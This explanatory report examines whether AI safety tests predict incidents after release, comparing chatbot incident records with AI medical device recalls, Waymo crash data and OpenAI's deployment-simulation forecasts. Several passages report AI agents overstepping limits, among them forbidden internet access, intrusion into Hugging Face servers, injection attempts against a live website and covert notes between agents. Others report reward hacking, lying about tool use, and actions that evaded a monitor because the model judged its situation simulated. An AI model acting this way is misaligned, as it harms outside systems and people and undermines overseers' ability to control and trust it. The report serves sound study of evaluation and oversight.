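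Anthropic has since built a test around the incidents. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test distinguishes the model behind the worst incident, but its designers already knew which model that was, and a test built around a known failure usually detects that failure better than the next one. The models also took these actions only after describing some part of the situation as fake, which was true in this test.

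### Other incidents during testing

The Hugging Face intrusion belongs in the same group, but its warning was clearer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents had been leaving one another notes in a shared software store. An internal team saw some of this, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled an outage of the store in early July did not grasp its significance. They had the store rebuilt, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 11 July the agents were running their own code at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved 41 Hugging Face production servers.

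OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so no release decision applied to it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, reproducing one exploit and copying private test data into a public dataset. The GPT-5.6 Sol system card had reported that the model could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Reproducing one exploit doesn't contradict that. However, OpenAI thinks the message board let the agents do much more than any of them could have done alone, and a test of one agent at a time would not measure this.

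Comparing such cases can suggest what to test next. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Several of the Claude incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar case from October, when the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to inject database commands and impersonated its staff. Impossible tasks therefore seem to be a good way to test for recklessness, though nobody has counted the impossible tasks on which agents simply stopped.

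Better isolation would have prevented some but not all of these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### What collections of incidents add

A collection of incidents covers many more cases than anyone could trace in detail, but its value depends on what its compilers recorded. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) gathered 52 public incidents involving language models and AI agents from research papers, security reports, news stories and existing databases. The incidents date from March 2016 to January 2026. For each one, they asked whether protections around the model, such as permission checks, output filters and sandboxes,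 could have stopped it.

They judged that working protections would have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly contained 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's own goals, and it involved CICERO, Meta's AI for playing the board game Diplomacy.

These figures support the argument Ng and colleagues set out to make, that developers should not rely on a model's training alone. They can't show how well tests before release worked, because the coding rules didn't cover which tests a developer had run or what the results were. An incident that a permission check could have prevented may also be one that a test missed. The rules also tend to overstate how many incidents the protections would have prevented, since a coder who imagines a working filter will usually conclude that it would have worked. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern,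 not as proof of what caused each incident.

Anthropic did a stricter version of the same exercise by running its real safeguards on the transcripts of three of its incidents, rather than assuming what they would have caught. It found that its cyber misuse filters would have blocked all three. A different safeguard, which checks each action a coding agent proposes, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

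Public databases contain less detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its entry on the lost files, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The entry refers to multiple developers and to users around the world, but doesn't give the number of deletions or of people using the model.

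Developers also keep their own lists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm. Such a list shows which kinds of misuse people attempt, but it can't include misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

### Why these lists can't measure predictive validity

To work out how well a test predicts incidents, a researcher needs to know how many systems passed, how many failed, and how many in each group later had an incident. A list of incidents covers only systems that went wrong, and nearly all of those had passed any tests required for release.

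If every model in an incident database passed its pre-release tests, that is no evidence about whether the tests work. Suppose 100 models are tested, and 20 of them would each cause one incident if released. A good test blocks 15 of the 20, and the other five cause five incidents. A useless test passes all 100, and 20 incidents follow. In both cases, every model in the incident database passed its test.

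The lists also lack usage totals, so readers can't calculate how often incidents occur. Five deleted home folders would be alarming in 10,000 unprotected coding sessions but a very low rate in 50 million. A regulator can divide a driverless car company's crashes by the miles its cars have driven, but the OECD entry has no comparable total. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that harms from scams, fraud and other crimes that use AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

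Uneven reporting makes comparisons between developers even less reliable. If one company has 10 incidents and reports 8, and another has 20 and reports 4, the company with fewer incidents will appear to have twice as many. Differences like this are plausible because most disclosure is voluntary and many victims don't notice the incidents. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion itself.

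Before September 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki for software developers. It acknowledged this after outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the episode.

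Later that month OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If it meets these deadlines, its count of disclosed incidents will rise even if its models behave no worse.

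Developers also act on the problems they find. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so it had little time to cause harm. A researcher who compared the total harm from each version might therefore find that the worst version had caused the least. A developer might never release an even worse model, and then researchers would have no real-world outcome to compare with its failed test.

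### Harms that a gate prevented

Defenders of a gate can fairly reply that it deserves credit for the incidents it prevents. When OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* recorded the decision, but any harm the halt prevented can't appear in an incident database. A gate can also prevent harm without stopping a release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards by using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. It says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, addresses it and tests again. Jailbreaks it closes before an attacker uses them are successes that produce no incident to report.

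The incidents that follow a release don't show how many others the gate prevented, just as crashes by people who passed a driving test don't show how many crashes the test prevented by failing others. Nor does an absence of incidents, by itself, show that the gate worked, because there may have been none to prevent. Counts of blocked activity are not a reliable substitute. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, but it also says that they can get in the way of harmless users. Some of the increase will therefore be false alarms, and some of the people the safeguards stopped may have moved to another model.

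Defenders of pass-or-fail testing have a stronger case if the developer recorded what happened when a version failed before release. A dated entry could give the version, the test it failed, what the developer changed and how the repaired version did on fresh prompts. If the developer also reported how often the rejected version misbehaved on recorded conversations, outsiders could check whether the test had found a real problem.

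## Reading the record where AI products need a licence: medical devices and driverless cars

Governments license AI medical devices and driverless cars and record what goes wrong with them afterwards. Researchers therefore know how many products passed, some of the evidence behind each pass and, for cars, how far they have driven, which is much of the information missing from lists of chatbot incidents.

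### How little testing a medical clearance can require

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) clearance route. The company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the agency has already cleared, which doesn't normally require clinical data (Healthcare Brew, 2025). The stricter De Novo route, for new kinds of device, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

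Gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, because a company can get a tenth device cleared by comparing it with the ninth, even if the first in the chain had little clinical testing. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this criticism and reports that 78% of the cleared devices are for radiology. A program can be good at finding a shadow on a scan without helping patients, and for nearly all of these devices, nobody has tested whether patients benefit.

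### Recalls with and without clinical evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

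The study estimates that only 3.4% of devices were recalled in their first year, so the 43% figure is not the share of devices that failed in that time. The recall rate then fell to about 1.6% a year in the second and third years and 0.9% a year in the next two. The risk of a recall is therefore highest just after clearance, when a regulator has little evidence besides the pass.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval, 1.6 to 4.7). They counted both tests on stored patient data and trials that followed new patients as validation. They adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

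A year later, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, asked much the same question about 903 devices from the same FDA list. Their raw figures also favour the devices with clinical evidence:

| Devices | Number | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
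| No such study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The last two rows suggest that hardware, rather than testing, could explain some of the threefold gap between the first two. A scanner with AI inside it has more parts that can fail than a program that reads scans. Hardware would therefore account for part of the gap if devices that include it also report clinical studies less often. To explain the whole gap, 57% of the devices without a study would have to include hardware, compared with 5% of those with one, which seems unlikely.

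When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and about 30 other factors, most of the gap disappeared. They estimate that a typical device has a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one, but both estimates have wide ranges that overlap almost completely. They still name missing study information as one of the most important factors, but they required only an 80% probability that a factor raises the risk, rather than the usual 95%.

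The adjustment may also have controlled for too much, because some of the factors were problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. Suppose a company skips clinical testing, hospitals then report faults, and the company recalls the device. A model that holds the fault reports constant removes part of the effect of skipping the testing. The true relative risk is probably between the adjusted figure of about 1.3 and the raw figure of 3.

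The value of requiring a clinical study depends heavily on where the true effect falls in that range. Of the 723 devices whose study status is known, 218 (30%) had no clinical study. By refusing all 218, the FDA would have prevented 57% of recalls among the 723 if the raw figures reflect cause and effect, or about 37% if the adjusted figures do. Refusing 30% at random would have prevented 30%. Of the 218 refused devices, 201 would have had no recall during the study period.

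In the 2025 study, company type predicted recalls even more strongly than validation did. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. A simpler explanation is that these companies sell more devices. A device used in 2,000 hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than the same device used in two. Neither study adjusted for the number of devices in use.

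Both studies compare devices by whether a clinical study existed, not by how well the devices scored. Careful companies may be more likely both to run a trial and to check their code. If so, forcing a careless company to run a trial would help less than the figures imply.

### What a recall shows about harm

A recall is a manufacturer's decision to correct or withdraw a product because someone found a problem worth fixing, whether or not it hurt a patient. Of the 43 recalled devices in the 2026 study, 22 had no matching problem report in either of the two safety databases the researchers searched. Some of those recalls may have fixed a fault before it harmed anyone, but the researchers could also have missed reports filed under another name.

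The opposite error, a fault that never reaches the record, is probably more common. If a program misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for years, and by then few people would think to blame the software. Companies can also fix a fault in a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues had to leave such updates out. Companies that look harder for faults may also have more of them on record, as with lists of AI incidents.

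Manufacturers blamed 109 of the 182 recall events on diagnostic or measurement errors, which are failures at the device's main job. In the later study, the most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was how people used them, which a clinical study on clean, stored data would be unlikely to reveal. Nor is it very reassuring just to know that a device has been studied. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported clinical performance studies, and only four of those 13 gave details of the study's design.

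### Permits for driverless cars

No federal agency approves self-driving software before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, so any approval beforehand is up to the states.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. To charge passengers for rides, it needs separate permits from another state agency.

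According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, but only six have a permit to test without one. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed an earlier version of all three stages when, in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its robotaxis in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, and Cruise lost its permits. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had passed the same stages.

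### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the company's September 2026 update, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus en conduite autonome* (2026). In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company claimed 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. By those figures, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

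The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from less driving. Driverless car companies report minor bumps that human drivers would never mention to the police, so the IIHS researchers counted only crashes serious enough for a police report. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they judged that 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars met that standard. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo would have needed about 203 such crashes to match the human rate, so the result would reverse only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than roughly 140 of its crashes.

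The most serious crashes are still so rare that chance can noticeably affect the results. Over the 221 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 47 fewer. That means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

It also matters which human-driven cars the robotaxis are compared with. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests comparing them with cars of the same age that have driver-assistance features, since the average car on the road is older. It also quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thinks the consistency of the results across locations supports the conclusion.

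These crash rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. But they provide almost no evidence that the permit tests predicted that safety, because the companies that never got a permit have no comparable record.

Driving 50,000 miles without a crash reveals little about a car's safety. A car as crash-prone as the human drivers in the insurance study would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without a police-reportable crash, and one as safe as Waymo's would have a 94% chance. The likelihood ratio of a clean run, for the worse car against the safer one, is therefore 0.87. A regulator who initially thought the two equally likely would still see a 47% chance, after a clean run, that the car was the worse one. California therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case and on what happens after release.

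### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is unusually specific about the cause.

The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car. The combination could go wrong even if neither the feature nor the new prediction method was faulty by itself. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September.

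Waymo found the cause in October. It deployed a repair between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, after every car had received the new software. Police had issued 12 citations, and nobody had been hit.

At the time, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. Twelve citations in roughly nine weeks is one per 1.5 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 3% chance of producing one. Citations undercount violations, but even at five times that rate, the test would probably have missed the problem. Scenario tests address this by letting engineers stage a stopped school bus thousands of times, but the engineers still have to think of the right variation, in this case one where the software classifies the car as obstructing the bus.

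The repair also passed Waymo's validation, but the incidents continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair was complete.

The fact that most of the school bus incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence against the repair than it sounds, because the fleet drove far more miles afterwards. It covered about 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the repair, and about 80 million more by the end of March. A repair that cut the rate per mile by 70% would still leave over half the incidents in the later period. NHTSA has withheld the total count, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software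 Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rates before and after the repair. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had detected enough to stop the car and send the query, so a test of the software alone might have counted this as a success.

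### Closed freeways and standing water

Waymo has had more trouble fixing another fault. After several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, the DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo took corrective action. Waymo issued a recall in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

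Nobody was hurt on Highway 101. Waymo does test before it expands, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. But later that month the company filed another recall, over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that it still had no final repair. Earlier in the year, an NHTSA recall notice covered cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo had no permanent repair for that problem either, so it began by limiting where and when the cars could drive.

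Judged only by injuries, the car is one of the safest drivers in California, but its near misses with road workers show that it keeps making the same dangerous mistake. Both assessments are accurate, and a test that predicts one record well could be useless for predicting the other.

### Whether simulation forecasts the road record

Driverless car companies test new software in simulation before releasing it, so they could compare each version's simulated crashes and violations with what it later did on the road. There seem to be no published figures for this comparison. The school bus recall report mentions successful validation but gives no number of scenarios, pass mark or expected failure rate after the repair.

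California does publish one kind of test result. Companies must report when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers a year of these reports. It is hard to use them to check whether companies with fewer takeovers per mile have fewer crashes once they are licensed, because only Waymo has a large enough driverless record and takeover rates also depend on how cautious the safety drivers are.

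Waymo could make a better comparison itself, because it has test results for many released versions of its software and, often, millions of miles of driving with each. The school bus fault suggests that the comparison would have to cover specific behaviours, because a version can be good at avoiding crashes overall and still be worse around buses.

### Why a chatbot is harder to judge

Waymo completed, or at least attempted, a full repair within eight weeks of the first known school bus incident. For AI medical devices, the median time between authorisation and recall was 15 months in the 2026 study, and in the 2025 study 20 recall events had stayed unresolved for more than three years. Much of this difference comes from how visible the failures are. Waymo owns and monitors its cars, and the Austin bus had its own cameras, but a wrong reading of a scan leaves no such evidence.

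Chatbot errors are harder to notice than car crashes, and often harder to notice than misread medical scans. Someone who takes bad advice about a drug may never learn that it was bad, and the developer sees only the conversation. There is also no obvious human rate of harm to compare with. Waymo's cars replace human drivers on the same streets, and the police have counted those drivers' crashes for decades. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, searched the web or ignored the pain, and the chatbot's effect on their risk depends on which of these they would have done.

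The FDA clears a device for a stated use, and California can keep a robotaxi off freeways. These limits let regulators define what a test should cover and withdraw permission for one part of what a product does. A general-purpose model has no stated use narrow enough for that. A developer can block questions about drug doses, but users can rephrase them. Some users will also try hard to get around the block, whereas few robotaxi passengers try to make the car crash.

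An agent that works in other companies' systems adds a further difficulty because it may harm people who don't know it exists. To calculate a rate like crashes per million miles for such an agent, a regulator would have to choose a task, define failure, and obtain the usage totals that incident lists lack. The rate would apply only to that task, much as Waymo's record on city streets was a poor guide to how its cars would behave at a closed freeway ramp.

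## Comparing test results with behaviour after release

A chatbot has no equivalent of crashes per million miles, but its developer can count how often its replies go wrong. If the developer records a predicted misbehaviour rate before release and measures the real rate afterwards, it can find out whether its tests were a good guide. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposed something similar for regulators. Before approving a model, a regulator would ask the developer to predict test results before running the tests, and would trust its safety claims less if the predictions were poor.

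In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues have since compared forecasts of how four GPT-5 models would behave with how they behaved in real use. The study is the most direct evidence so far on whether testing a general-purpose model shows how it will behave after release.

### How a deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard everything that followed.
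2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any they find to their list.
4. A second model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies.

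If the grader flags 12 of 100,000 simulated replies for hateful content, the forecast rate is 12 per 100,000. Comparing this with the rate measured after release shows the forecast's error.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The sample left out business accounts, outside developers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what people do with these models, mainly ordinary chat.

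### Predicting which way a rate will move

OpenAI's usual safety benchmark consists of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers compared it with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, giving 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13 (54%), about as often as chance, and the simulation did so in 12 (92%). Over all 27 changes, the difficult prompts were right in 16 and the simulation in 20.

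The gap between 54% and 92% comes from only five changes, three of which concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the difficult extremism prompts, so the benchmark couldn't indicate a direction, and the researchers counted that as a miss. Among the ten changes that don't concern extremism, the difficult prompts predicted the right direction for seven and the simulation for nine.

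Counting those misses is still fair, because a benchmark that every model passes gives no warning. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist replies in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 while the benchmark showed no failures. The benchmark could also exaggerate an improvement. For help with non-violent crime, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between the same two models, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

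Both percentages are also limited because nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. A developer has to rely on the changes the simulation forecasts. In the published figures for the same nine categories, the simulation forecast a change of at least that size 12 times. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those cases, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in 7. Forecasts of a large change were therefore usually right about the direction, but the real change was often smaller.

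### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated the correlation on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold difference counts the same whether it is from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 100. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

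Much of the correlation in those forecasts arises because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. Anyone who knew the previous model's rates could predict that pattern without running a simulation. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives 0.87, and the median error is again a factor of about 1.5.

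Chan had suggested comparing a developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model. The no-change guess is a similar check, and Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat it. It did so for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but not on average (p = 0.66). These seven show how much the results varied:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change guess) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
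|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average depends on how the researchers scored each forecast. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

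−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is the real rate, q. For rare events, a wrong forecast, p, adds a penalty of about q ln(q/p) − q + p, which depends on how common the misbehaviour is as well as on the size of the error. With rates per 100,000, the simulation's forecast for made-up facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which added about 105 points. Its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 but added only about 73 points.

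With 20 categories, one or two can decide the result. Without the category for made-up facts, the simulation would have beaten the no-change guess on average, while without the one for lying about tools, where it did best, it would have lost by much more.

The simulation and the no-change guess tied on average, but the simulation is more useful for deciding on a release because only it can predict that a misbehaviour will become more common. It clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 did. But it didn't predict the 2.5-fold rise in emotional reliance, one of the misbehaviours most likely to hurt someone.

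The forecasts for disallowed content also tended to be too low. The 11 forecasts total about 222 per 100,000, and the real rates total about 312. Chan points out that underestimating a danger may be worse than overestimating it, because it can lead a developer to release a model that does more harm than expected.

### The calculator hacking forecast

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. For instance, if a user asked what a week's holiday would cost, the model might enter the calculation into the browsing tool and present the result as something it had looked up. The result could well be correct, but the user would be wrong about where it came from. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developer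 wanted.

This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period, and their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. That is a point in favour of replaying conversations, which can reveal misbehaviour that no one thought of in advance. But the researchers already knew about the habit when they ran the audit, and finding one fairly common misbehaviour is little evidence of how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

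The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. Calculator hacking was predicted to fall by 85%, from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it more than tripled to 35.2.

To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own recent conversations. Both the model and the conversations now matched real use, so any large remaining error had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as the tools or the software that generates replies. The researchers compared this run with the original simulation to see how much the change in users' conversations mattered. The errors from these two sources multiply, and they can partly cancel if they point in opposite directions.

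Changes in the conversations alone would have made forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The surroundings must therefore account for an error of at least a factor of eight for calculator hacking (21 divided by 2.5). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since corrected. Engineers can fix software, so this is more encouraging than an unpredictable change in users' habits would be, but it doesn't help anyone who has to use a forecast before knowing which numbers are wrong. OpenAI concedes that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell a real warning from a fault in the simulation.

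### When the researchers made the forecasts

A forecast is most convincing if the researchers make it before the event and never change it. Only 20 of the 60 pairs used to calculate the correlation of 0.91 come close to meeting that standard. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could have known the outcomes while they developed the method.

For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation. They later found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, and corrected both:

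| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | p-value against the no-change guess | p-value against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

A low value is evidence that the simulation was better. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The advantage over difficult prompts in the last row is borderline, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

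The difficult prompts were also a fairly weak baseline in this comparison. They don't produce a forecast rate, so the researchers had to convert benchmark scores into rates by fitting a line for each kind of content through the results of only three earlier models. The same benchmark might have done better with more models or a better conversion.

The researchers also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The audit after release found none. This supports the prediction only if the audit reliably detects any new misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations, which the researchers assumed.

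### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older models. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new replies in 100,000 of these chats. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 64% of the time.

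*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. That may be accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to tell whether a model's fault rate has doubled.

Errors were about 37 times as large for six misbehaviours as for the rest. These six mostly arise when a model uses tools or does longer tasks, and they include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. WildChat is a poor source of such tasks, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user and 3% contained only a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader only raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from a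 factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

Researchers can use public chats to compare models from different companies, which they can't do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked an OpenAI model to flag any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97).

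This agreement is between two tests, so it can't establish that either one predicts how models behave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that overall Petri scores may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare, serious ones Petri is meant to elicit. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. A second grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

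### Apollo's precursor tests

Developers can look for early warning of a dangerous ability by testing for a precursor, a simpler skill that the ability should require. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether this worked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developer or user wants. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, designed its precursor tests in May 2024 and published fuller scheming tests that December.

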